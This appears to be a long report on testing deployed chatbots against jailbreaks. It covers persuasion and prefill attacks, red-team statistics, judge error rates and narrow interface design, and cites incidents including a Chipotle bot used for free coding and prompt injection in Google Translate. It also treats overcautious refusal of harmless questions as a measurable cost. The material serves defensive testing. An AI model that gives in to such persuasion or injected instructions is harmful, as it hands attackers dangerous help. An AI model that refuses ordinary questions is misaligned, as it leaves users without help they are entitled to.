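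A refusal disappoints a user much as a correction does, so a model that has learned to give in to users on facts might also give in on refusals. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they similarly suggest that raters teach models to yield to social pressure by rewarding polite and cooperative answers.

The link between training for user approval and jailbreaks is still only a proposal. To test it, someone would need to train two copies of a model that differed only in how much user approval counted, then try the same persuasion on both. The Wharton team could not do this because it worked with finished commercial models. The direction of the effect is also unclear, since the same kind of training teaches models to refuse.

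A case in *The Assistant Axis* offers slight evidence against the proposal. A simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen increasingly encouraged the delusion as it drifted away from the assistant character. When the researchers replayed the user's messages while holding the model to that character, its replies were more measured. If approval training had made the assistant character itself give in too easily, holding the model to it should not have helped. But this was only one conversation, and it involved flattery rather than a harmful request.

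### Whether persuasion needs a chat window

Meincke and colleagues' other explanation, which doesn't involve approval, is that models learn to respond to persuasion from their training text. Books and online discussions are full of people deferring to experts, returning favours and treating relatives more leniently than strangers, so a model trained on them learns which replies usually follow such cues. If this is the main reason persuasion works, it should work wherever a user can type freely, with or without a friendly character.

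The Wharton scarcity test is some evidence for this. Its message to an imaginary chemistry service was written in JSON rather than conversational language. JSON is a format that programs use to exchange data. A notice in one field that the service was about to restart raised compliance from 54% to 63%. In the published examples from 2026, commitment was the only persuasion technique that required an earlier exchange.

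An experiment from August 2026 also suggests that persuasion seldom needs a long conversation. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues trained a model to persuade four other models and allowed it up to five messages per request. The first message was enough for 63% to 71% of the requests, depending on the target, and two messages were enough for 78% to 91%.

These figures probably overstate how quickly persuasion works in general. Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker for succeeding early, and the same classifier supplied the training reward and judged the final results. The four targets were small, older open-weight models. Still, a product that kept no memory of earlier messages would have stopped only a minority of these attacks.

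Appeals to a relationship or an earlier commitment also accounted for few of the successes: 7.8% against the most broadly persuadable target and at most 2.5% against the others. Most successes came from stories and logical arguments. The attacker chose its own tactics, so this does not prove that the models would have resisted the other tactics. But stories and arguments don't require the model to seem like a friend, which again suggests that free text is the main weakness.

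Nobody in these studies sent the same persuasive message to both a chat assistant and a tool without a character, so we don't know how much the character itself adds to the risk. Removing the character could even increase the risk, as removing the chat template did for Llama 3. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models at the assistant end of the scale very rarely gave harmful answers. An operator who replaces a chatty assistant with a plain text tool should check that the tool still refuses harmful requests.

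### How little skill an attacker needs

Persuasion matters more because people already know how to do it than because it is a new kind of attack. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, with as many attempts as they liked. Of the 46 who rated themselves as knowing little about jailbreaking, 39 began by simply asking for the story, which never worked.

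Many novices then found a working jailbreak by themselves. Some thought of claiming that the story would protect somebody, and everyone who tried this got a detailed answer at least once. The self-rated experts did better overall, but they often copied known jailbreaks, while the novices' attempts were more varied. Letting half the participants use ChatGPT as an assistant made no statistically significant difference. GPT-3.5 was much easier to jailbreak than current models, so the study's success rates are less useful than what it shows about people.

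The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected also came mostly from amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 79% did so only once. Both studies fit what Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, that people "may not need to be computer security experts" to misuse a model.

People with little skill can get more out of some requests than others. Anyone can read a fake news story and decide whether it is convincing, but someone who talks a model into explaining a chemical synthesis still has to work out whether the explanation is correct. The Wharton team's judge gave full marks for specific quantities, temperatures or yields, but nobody tested whether the method would work.

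## Testing a deployment and reading the results

Published attacks can show an operator which weaknesses to look for, but not how a particular product will respond to those attacks. The garden shop's assistant combines a model with a system prompt, a message limit and perhaps a filter, and probably nobody else has tested that combination. The operator should write down the rules of the test before sending the first attack, because changing them afterwards makes it easy to get a flattering result.

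### Naming the harms and the attacker

A test needs a list of the harms that matter. Davies reported needing about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful purposes. A model that is hard to jailbreak on the subjects its developer protects most may therefore be easy to jailbreak on the ones an operator cares about. The garden shop sells pesticides, so its list would include poisoning, along with things a stranger might want from any free model, such as fraudulent emails.

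The operator should describe the attacker just as specifically, including which parts of the conversation text the attacker controls. A bored teenager may give up after ten refusals, while a fraudster can run a script all night from several accounts. Safeguards that are good enough to stop the teenager could therefore fail against the fraudster.

### Testing the whole product

Most published scores come from testing a model through an API. The product that users see may add filters, a memory of earlier chats or a button for editing a refused message, and each of these can make an attack easier or harder.

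*Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2026, describes a covert test of products in ordinary use. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) summarises the results. GAO gave two of the four platforms a bombing scenario and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. It obtained a plan it considered feasible from each in under 12 hours. This is good evidence that a determined person could misuse the finished products despite their safeguards. However, the test does not provide a success rate, and GAO's summary does not match the plans to the platforms, so readers cannot use it to choose between them.

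The test should also use the same settings as the deployment. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran models at high reasoning levels because extra reasoning generally makes them harder to jailbreak. If the garden shop turns reasoning down to save money, it should do the same in the test. It should also test the model once without the shop's own filter, to learn how much it relies on the filter to prevent jailbreaks.

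### Covering each kind of attack

Pasting in famous jailbreaks is a poor test, because providers patch exact prompts that circulate widely, but the methods behind them often still work with new wording. The tester should therefore cover the methods, alone and in combination: rewriting the rules, fictional framing, unusual forms, splitting, gradual escalation and persuasion, plus prefill and template markers if customers can reach them.

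Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, did this on a large scale. They broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks:

- 23 ways of embedding a harmful request
- 21 additions, such as a persona or invented earlier messages
- 17 changes of form, such as an encoding
- 6 scripted follow-up messages

These allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tried 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced attacker chose. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

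Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the testing had three rounds. In the first, a combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain. Combinations that passed then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. In the third round, they had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain to count as universal jailbreaks. A small first round like this rarely rejects an effective combination. One that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it, and one that works 10% of the time has a 0.5% chance.

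The expert's combinations jailbroke the two weaker models far more often than random combinations did, but both methods found much the same weak points. Across ten pairings of model and domain, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. An operator without an expert can therefore use random combinations to find where a product is weak, but not to measure how often an expert's attacks would succeed.

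### Fixing the number of tries

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in early December 2026, gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The first column of figures below is Gray Swan's, and the others apply the formula to it:

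| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

All three rates look small, and if attempts were independent, the gap between the models would nearly vanish for an attacker with 200 tries. But real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1.4% came from 14 requests in every 1,000 that always worked and 986 that never did. The chance of at least one success in fifty tries at a randomly chosen request would be 1.4%, rather than the 51% calculated by assuming independence.

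Gray Swan's public competitions show how uneven attempts are in practice. In one set of figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of over 1,200 per person, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, nearly everyone who made even 200 attempts would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some participants probably gave up early and others were better at it, but the totals don't show how much each factor mattered.

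The formula can also overstate safety, because attackers can learn from each refusal and reuse a universal jailbreak once they find one. It can understate safety if the provider notices a run of blocked requests and closes the account.

Measuring the effect of retries is better than calculating it. The tester fixes the number of messages per conversation, of tries per request and of restarts, and decides whether the attacker may edit refused messages. The results should then give the share of requests that succeeded after one try, after ten and after the full budget. These limits matter a great deal, as the tests with tighter budgets in *MT-JailBench* showed.

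### Checking the judges

The simplest way to decide which answers count as successes is to use a program that looks for phrases typical of a refusal and counts every answer without them as a success. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026*, by a small research project called Failure First, reports that a model acting as judge confirmed only 20.1% of the successes that such keyword rules had found.

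Timm and colleagues used three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.4 mini. One scored how fully the answer complied, another whether it addressed the request, and the third how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it passed all three. People then labelled 600 answers, and after the team rechecked the disagreements, the judges matched the human labels 89% of the time. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

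Those error rates make strong products look worse than they are and weak products look better. If 1% of 10,000 answers were real successes, the judges would catch about 76 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 228 others. The measured rate would be 3%, and three out of four flagged answers would be false alarms. If half the answers were real successes, the measured rate would be 39%.

When a product does well on the test, a person should read every flagged answer. A sample is enough when it does badly, because the operator already knows that it needs work. In both cases someone should also read some of the answers that the judges did not flag, since the judges missed about a third of the successful attacks for biological requests.

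### Finding out whether the answer is any use

An answer can satisfy a judge and still be useless. A model may comply but give vague or invented instructions, and in a long procedure small chances of error add up. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole procedure has a 60% chance. At 80% per step, it has an 11% chance. A beginner may not be able to tell which step is wrong.

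StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, scores how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused. Its creators found that earlier scoring methods had exaggerated how well many jailbreaks worked, and that jailbreaks which overcame refusals also tended to make the model less capable. Ulurmak and Kurban credit it with standardising an important part of this kind of testing, but found no single method that everyone applies to the leading models.

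Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called the loss of ability that jailbreaking can cause the "jailbreak tax". This loss now looks like poor protection, since Timm and colleagues cite newer research by Zhu and colleagues (2026) indicating that it disappears as models become more capable. It may still depend on the method, because most prefills made gpt-oss-120b considerably worse at maths.

A specific, convincing answer can still be wrong, and the FAR.AI judges did not check accuracy. Operators can estimate how much an attack reduces accuracy without producing anything dangerous by trying the same attack on harmless questions of similar difficulty whose answers they know. If the model still gets those right, they should assume that its harmful answers are about as good as its ordinary ones.

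### Testing harmless requests as well

A product that refuses everything would pass every test described so far. The garden shop's customers need to know which plants are poisonous to dogs, and an overcautious assistant might refuse to tell them. If 10,000 customers ask ordinary questions each week and the assistant refuses 1% of them, it fails to help 100 customers a week.

The best comparison is between similar harmless and harmful requests, such as that question and a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. Its experts also wrote four to seven questions for each adversarial prompt, to give a judge specific points to check in the answer.

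Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes an older set of 450 prompts, which mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. The page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The published responses came from models running without a system prompt, so an operator whose prompt tells the assistant to be cautious may get many more wrongful refusals than those results suggest.

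In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a safety index in *Toward a safer future*. The index averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. It draws on five tests, one of which uses common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids arguments over what a model ought to refuse but leaves out many of the borderline cases that cause problems for a public product. Operators should also look at the two rates separately, because a cautious model and a permissive one can get the same average.

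### Testing again after every change

An earlier test result may no longer hold after a change to the model, system prompt or settings. When FAR.AI compared two versions of Grok, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer version had about as many as before or more. A retest on biology alone would have shown a clear improvement and missed the lack of one in the other domains.

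Conley and Chang suggest publishing success rates for each family of attack with every release, and holding back a deployment if results worsen for the attacks or content types that already cause the most trouble. They also suggest manually reviewing any model whose single-message and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Based on their results, GPT-5.4 would need a review, with a gap of 22 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 would not, with a gap of 9.

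The operator should run the same set of attacks in every test, so that results can be compared over time, and add a new set each time. Without new attacks, a team may fix only the failures on prompts in its own test.

### How current models do

FAR.AI tested these four models in June and July 2026. A combination counts here if it was a universal jailbreak in at least one domain:

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
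|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated cost of a random search fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. The ranking seems solid, because errors by the judges could not plausibly turn 385 successes into none. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, and they tested each model through its provider's API, where such layers can operate.

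The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures jailbreaking effort by the time it takes. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system tested was still vulnerable. The gap Davies described between biological misuse and other harms on one model was about 30-fold, so the choice of harm can matter nearly as much as a generation of improvement.

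Gray Swan's newer figures, which cover 54 models, also show large differences between models. In its November competition, the share of attempts that broke the model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in the tracker overall.

### Comparing scores from different tests

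Two testers can correctly report very different attack success rates for the same product, depending on whether they count requests blocked before reaching the model. If the provider's filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 30 and answers ten, the attack success rate for the whole product is 10%. The cloud company Ubicloud excludes the blocked requests and reports them separately, which here would give a rate of 25%, or ten of the 40 requests that reached the model. The 25% rate is better for judging the model, and the 10% rate for judging the product.

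Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup fairly reflects what a motivated attacker can reach, but it does not allow a fair comparison of refusal training alone. It may also understate the safety of an open-weight model that the garden shop runs behind its own filter.

The type of attack can change a ranking completely. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better resistance. One of its tests, PAIR, adapts the attack to the model's replies:

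| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attack (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

The results on the fixed jailbreaks give an operator little reason to prefer one of these models to another. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, scored 99 on the adaptive attack, better than any of them. That score does not measure how the model handles prefill, which worked on nearly every open-weight model that Struppek and colleagues tried.

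Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know at least the exact model and settings, the attacker's access, the number of tries, the judge and the number of test cases. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When a test finds no jailbreak

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned in its announcement that this is "not a certificate of safety". By a rough calculation, if 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The test therefore can't confidently rule out rates below about 0.3%, and 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

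The $14,000 figure is a lower limit that depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched, so more searching without success would have raised it even if the models had stayed the same. Well-funded criminals or a hostile government could afford far more.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running them on every request would have cost too much. Such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 AISI introduced one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against these models. Like the circuit breakers that did badly against Crescendo, the defences tested in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) had stopped nearly all existing automated attacks but did not hold up against people attacking over several turns.

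A small operator faces a simpler version of the same limit. If the garden shop sends 100 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could easily be 1.4%, because at that rate 100 independent attacks would all fail 24% of the time. The shop would need about 300 attacks, all unsuccessful, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones it had tried.

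## Choosing a narrower interface than open chat

An operator unhappy with a test result can keep the same model and change what customers can send and receive. The garden shop, for example, could replace its text box with a menu of plants. From 2020 to 2022, OpenAI made developers justify their choice of interface. It reviewed applications built on its GPT-3 models before they went live and rarely accepted open-ended chatbots.

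### OpenAI's review of each application

When OpenAI opened its API to a limited group in June 2020, GPT-3 had no refusal training, so most of the protection had to come from the product around it. OpenAI (2020) explained that by September every application had to pass a "production review". Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky and open-ended it was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

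OpenAI called this last point a key factor. It used "open-ended" to mean that people could easily produce large amounts of customised text from any prompt, which it thought made a product especially easy to misuse. It suggested limiting topics and the length of inputs and outputs, filtering content, monitoring use, restricting access and keeping a person in the loop. Several of these measures would also work in a chat product.

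A program that answered questions from a file of prepared answers was likely to pass OpenAI's review. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a 2021 guide for developers, builds one and concludes that OpenAI's guidelines put it in the "almost-always approvable" group. But in *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a staff member told a developer that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". According to documentation quoted by another participant, however, OpenAI occasionally approved a social chatbot if the developer could reliably hold it to a short list of topics, but it did not allow flirtatious or romantic ones.

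A reply in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, quoted OpenAI's list of risks, which included wrong medical information, racist or sexist persuasion, distress and incitement to violence. All of these can affect a user who has no intention of misusing the chatbot. One developer complained that the rules had changed halfway through a project, and argued that a character in a game could hardly misinform anyone about the real world. The complaint about timing seems fair, but the argument about games is weaker, because a player with a free text box can ask the character about something other than the game.

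### Project December

In September 2020 the game developer Jason Rohrer launched Project December, a website where people could talk to GPT-3 playing a friendly character called Samantha. Rohrer later let users create their own characters. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, users only had to write a sample of the character's speech and a description of the two roles. One user, Joshua Barbeau, created a character that imitated his fiancée, who had died years earlier, and found that the conversations eased his grief.

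OpenAI stepped in when Rohrer asked for a larger quota. It required him to stop users from creating characters, add a filter to block sensitive topics, and use a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language. Rohrer objected that only a system with a thorough understanding of language could judge what was safe, and that the only such system was GPT-3, the one OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI cut off the service in September 2021.

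The condition about custom characters is the most relevant to interface design. Someone who writes a character's description controls the text before the conversation, much as an API caller controls the system prompt. Without that control, users could still have chatted openly with Samantha, but they would have lost the easiest way to set up a character who agrees to anything. There is little sign that anyone had used custom characters that way. In the quoted parts of its email, OpenAI acknowledges that people found the service valuable and objects that it broke the guidelines, but doesn't cite a case of harm.

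### Why the rules loosened

OpenAI relaxed the process in steps. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for the API and credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before they went live. OpenAI made larger changes the following autumn, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025). From 25 October 2022, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval. From 9 November, they no longer had to register their applications, and OpenAI relied on monitoring to find violations. Three weeks later, it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot.

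In *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers on the forum took the October change to mean that they would now assess their own apps. They could launch sooner, but some worried that OpenAI might block a product after they had spent months on it.

In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* (March 2023), a spokesperson gave two reasons for ending the review: the "overwhelming majority" of applications had passed it, and OpenAI's monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. Neither reason was that open-ended products had turned out to be safer than expected. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI was also under pressure to make a profit, and that automation could let it accept more developers. The high approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary, since developers who had read the rules had little reason to submit something OpenAI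 was almost certain to reject.

OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long misleading articles. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it then tried long-form generation with a small number of customers and found that the caps had "little effect on policy violations". OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk. The misuse it encountered included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, neither of which needs a long answer. OpenAI gives no figures for the pilot, so it is unclear how short the caps were or how small an effect it could have detected.

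### Bing's limit on turns

In February 2023, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge* that it was limiting users of Bing's chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty history. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. Search Engine Land linked the caps to examples people had shared of the chatbot gaslighting users and making racist remarks.

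The caps should have affected few users, judging by Microsoft's figures. The vast majority found what they wanted within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft still began raising the caps within days. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reported new limits of six turns per session and 60 per day, with a planned increase to 100 per day.

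The cap suited the problem Microsoft described because it prevented the long sessions that could confuse the model. It would have done less against deliberate misuse. With fifty turns a day in sessions of five, an attacker gets ten sessions, each starting with no record of earlier refusals. The persuasion attacks in *PsychJail* would all have fitted into one session, though a slow version of Crescendo would have been harder to complete. Microsoft's announcement gives no figures on misuse, so it can't be used to check any of this for Bing.

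### From fixed answers to open chat

Operators can choose from several designs between a fixed menu and an open chat window. This table shows which attacks could still produce harmful text that the operator did not write or approve:

| Interface | Odd wording or encoding | New rules, fiction or persuasion | Gradual escalation | Splitting into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among fixed answers | No | No | No | No |
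| Vetted text found for the user | No | No | No | No |
| Form with set fields | No | No | No | Only from listed options |
| One-shot task on free text | Yes | Yes, if the model follows the text | No | Yes |
| Chatbot for one subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open chat with limits | Yes | Yes | Within the limits | Yes |

The entries are inferences, not test results. They are based on what each design lets a user send and receive, assuming the operator has built it properly.

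**Fixed answers.** A customer types a question, the model picks one of eight prepared answers, and the shop's software displays it. The software has to discard anything else the model produces. A successful attack can then make the model pick the wrong answer but cannot make it write malware. A wrong answer might still tell a customer that a poisonous plant is safe for dogs, and if one of the eight answers issues a refund, people will try to trigger it. The shop also can't answer any question that the eight answers don't cover.

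OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Safety best practices*, suggests matching a customer's query to an existing support article instead of writing a new answer. A few hundred vetted articles can cover much more than eight answers, but a customer with heavy clay and a north-facing wall has to work out how the general advice applies. If the shop lets the model summarise or adapt the article, the model is writing new text and the attacks become possible again.

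**Forms.** According to the same guide, validated dropdown fields can be more secure than open text. If the garden shop offers 200 plants, 12 months and five questions, customers can make only 12,000 different requests. The shop could generate every answer in advance and have someone read the ones about poisons. The server must reject values that are not on the list, because a person can send it a request without using the web page. A form frustrates customers who can't name their problem, such as someone who sees yellow spots on a leaf. An "anything else?" box would help them but also let attackers write whatever they like.

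In **one-shot tasks**, a user pastes in some text and gets back a translation, summary or correction. Without a shared history, an attacker can't build on earlier answers but can still try repeatedly. Single-message attacks, such as phrasing a harmful request as verse or in the past tense, still work if the model treats the text as a request. An honest user can't ask for a change to the result, such as a less formal second paragraph, and has to start again.

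Limiting a chatbot to one subject, such as gardening, gives the operator a simpler test for requests, though it doesn't remove any style of attack by itself. A separate filter can reject a request for malware as unrelated to plants, without having to determine whether it is dangerous. Users lose some harmless off-topic help that the operator never meant to provide. The filter is least useful for harms within the subject, so the operator would still need to deal with questions about pesticides and poisoning.

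In open chat, a short limit on input prevents many-shot jailbreaking, and a limit on turns shortens gradual attacks. Neither limit does much to stop a single well-worded message. The limits mainly hurt people with long documents or complicated problems, who may be a small share of users but get the most out of the product.

### How much information an answer can carry

Information theory gives a way to compare the narrowest and widest designs. If a product can return N different answers, one answer carries at most

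log₂ N bits

of information. A choice among eight answers carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the model can write 500 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is

500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits

An attacker would need nearly 2,770 of the eight-way choices to receive that much. Unlike refusal training, the software guarantees this limit no matter how thoroughly the attacker has defeated the model's training, because it passes on only those choices.

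Ordinary writing carries far less information than the 8,300-bit maximum, since most sequences of 500 random tokens are gibberish. Suppose that real text carries 3 bits per token (an invented figure), so that a 500-token answer contains 1,500 bits. If an attacker could persuade the model to use the eight permitted answers as a code, each would carry 3 bits, and 500 requests would be enough to transmit the full text. An operator who relies on restricting the model to eight answers therefore also needs to limit the number of requests.

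The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how much harm it can do. An attacker who has nearly finished some work may need only one more bit, such as whether a program contains a flaw worth attacking. Cutting the answer limit from 500 tokens to 250 halves the maximum information to about 4,150 bits, but 250 tokens are still more than enough for a fraudulent email. This may be why the caps in OpenAI's pilot made so little difference. OpenAI still says in its current guide that limiting output tokens helps reduce misuse. That is plausible for very short outputs, but the guide gives no evidence for any particular length.

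The calculation also shows why a fixed format is not necessarily narrow. If a product returns a plant's name, a month and a "notes" field, the name and month carry a few bits each, but the notes can carry thousands.

### General models behind narrow products

Many products look narrow only because of their branding. One example is Pepper, an assistant that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) describes how developers noticed in March 2026 that Pepper would also answer complex programming questions. A Ukrainian summary of the story, *Спеціально для програмістів. Розробник перетворив чат-бота Chipotle на безкоштовного ШІ-помічника* (InternetUA, 2026), reports that one developer worked out how to use the service without an API key, and another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a popular coding tool. Dezendorf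 published the result, which gained more than 800 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub before Chipotle changed its service to block it.

Because of the second step, Dezendorf's users were no longer typing into Chipotle's chat window, so changing the window's appearance would not have affected them. Limits on length, topic or number of requests only work if the server enforces them. A lawyer interviewed for the story compared this use of Pepper to taking too many free samples in a shop, and doubted that it was hacking because Pepper was free and open to everyone.

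Amazon and Gap have had similar trouble. Shoppers got Amazon's assistant Rufus to do things outside its purpose, and one advertised it on X as a free way to use Claude. CX Foundation (2026) reported in March that Amazon, unlike Chipotle, had not tightened its controls. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, someone got the assistant on clothing retailer Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised to Gap.

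In these incidents, each company meant to offer a narrow service but offered a general model directed toward one subject. The incidents were not necessarily jailbreaks, and the models' refusal training may still have worked on dangerous requests. But an attacker who finds such a product gets free access to the model under the company's name, and the provider may hold the company responsible. This is one reason OpenAI's guide recommends sending an identifier for each user, so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt the whole company's access.

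Even a tool without a chat window can have this weakness. Google moved Google Translate to its Gemini models in late 2025. Soon afterwards, a Tumblr user found that adding an instruction to the text could make the tool answer a question instead of translating it. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported that a well-known jailbreaker had shown that the trick also worked on harmful questions. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, a post that reproduced the original result, concluded that however Google had specialised the model, it did not reliably separate text to process from instructions to follow.

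That is strong evidence against treating a one-shot tool as safe because of its purpose. It doesn't show that the tool was as easy to misuse as open chat, since nobody reported how often the trick worked. An operator can check for the same weakness in a few minutes by asking the product for something harmless and unrelated, such as a short program. If the garden shop's assistant writes one, the shop should test it as a general chatbot. An instruction in the system prompt to discuss only plants may reduce casual off-topic use, but it doesn't limit what the software can return, because the model may not follow it.

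### Whether chat is a careless default

Some designers think chat became the standard interface without enough thought. They argue that the "assistant" came from research on making models safe and helpful, and that its creators did not study whether conversation was the best way to use a model. Chat closely resembles messaging a friend, so people bring habits from human relationships to it. It also leaves nearly all the work of structuring a task to the user. These critics would prefer tools that make good uses easy, for instance by showing the model only the material for the current step, offering criticism of a draft at the press of a button, and presenting text without attributing it to an imaginary person.

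Much of this criticism is about overreliance and poor judgement rather than crime. A tool for checking arguments step by step may well help its users think, but it still accepts free text and sends it to a general model, so an attacker could use it in the same way as Google Translate. The case for replacing chat is therefore stronger for helping careful users than for stopping malicious ones.

One argument for open chat is that it can do a lot with little instruction. A customer who asks "How deep?" doesn't need to find the right form or repeat the name of the plant, and the assistant can ask for clarification. People also find uses that no designer would have listed. Barbeau found it helpful to talk to an imitation of his dead fiancée, which a menu written in 2020 would probably not have included. OpenAI wrote at the time that new applications were often surprising, "both positive and negative",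 and a designer who rules out the negative surprises in advance will also rule out some of the positive ones.

Conversation can also reveal why somebody wants something. A gardener and a poisoner could enter the same pesticide and quantity in a form, but in a chat the poisoner may mention wanting to kill a neighbour's dog. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier messages to recognise warning signs. This helps less against people who plan ahead, since they can invent an innocent purpose, and a conversation gives them more room to make it convincing.

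A less useful interface hurts the operator as well as customers. Doerer (2026), in *In customer service, third-party generative AI tools are beating brand chatbots*, reported research by the consultancy Gartner that found consumers' use of general AI tools had doubled in a year, while use of companies' own chatbots had not measurably increased since 2022. People may prefer a general assistant to a restricted one, but company chatbots may also be unpopular because they are slow or give poor answers.

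No controlled comparison settles whether narrower interfaces reduce misuse. OpenAI's rules, Microsoft's caps and the incidents with shop assistants did not involve giving similar people the same model through different interfaces and comparing the results. OpenAI's pilot comes closest, but it concerned only the length of outputs. A proper test would randomly assign users to a form, a one-shot text box or a chat window, and record both the harmful answers and the ordinary questions that went unanswered. It would also need paid attackers with the same aims and the same amount of time on each interface, because few ordinary customers of a garden shop try to misuse its assistant.

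Until someone runs that test, an operator has to reason from what the software allows. Designs that combine a form with open chat need particular care. Suppose the garden shop builds a form that handles 90% of its 10,000 weekly questions and leaves a chat box for the rest. Attackers will use the chat box, so the form will lower computing costs but barely reduce deliberate misuse. The shop could remove the chat box and send the other 1,000 questions to staff, but it would have to pay people to answer them.

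## Checking whether the misuse moves to other channels

If the garden shop takes down its chat box, someone who wanted it to write a fraudulent email can open a free account elsewhere a minute later. The shop no longer pays for the answer or has its name on it. That may be all the shop wants, but a model provider or a government has to ask whether people send fewer fraudulent emails overall.

### What becomes of a blocked attempt

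A person whose request fails can give up, try another interface to the same model, or go to a model with weaker safeguards. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the proportions. Out of 100 attempts at misuse, 50 succeed in chat. A restriction cuts that to 5, but half of the 95 blocked attempts move to another model, where 90% succeed. That adds about 43 successes, so about 48 attempts still succeed. In general,

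total = s + (100 − s) × m × q

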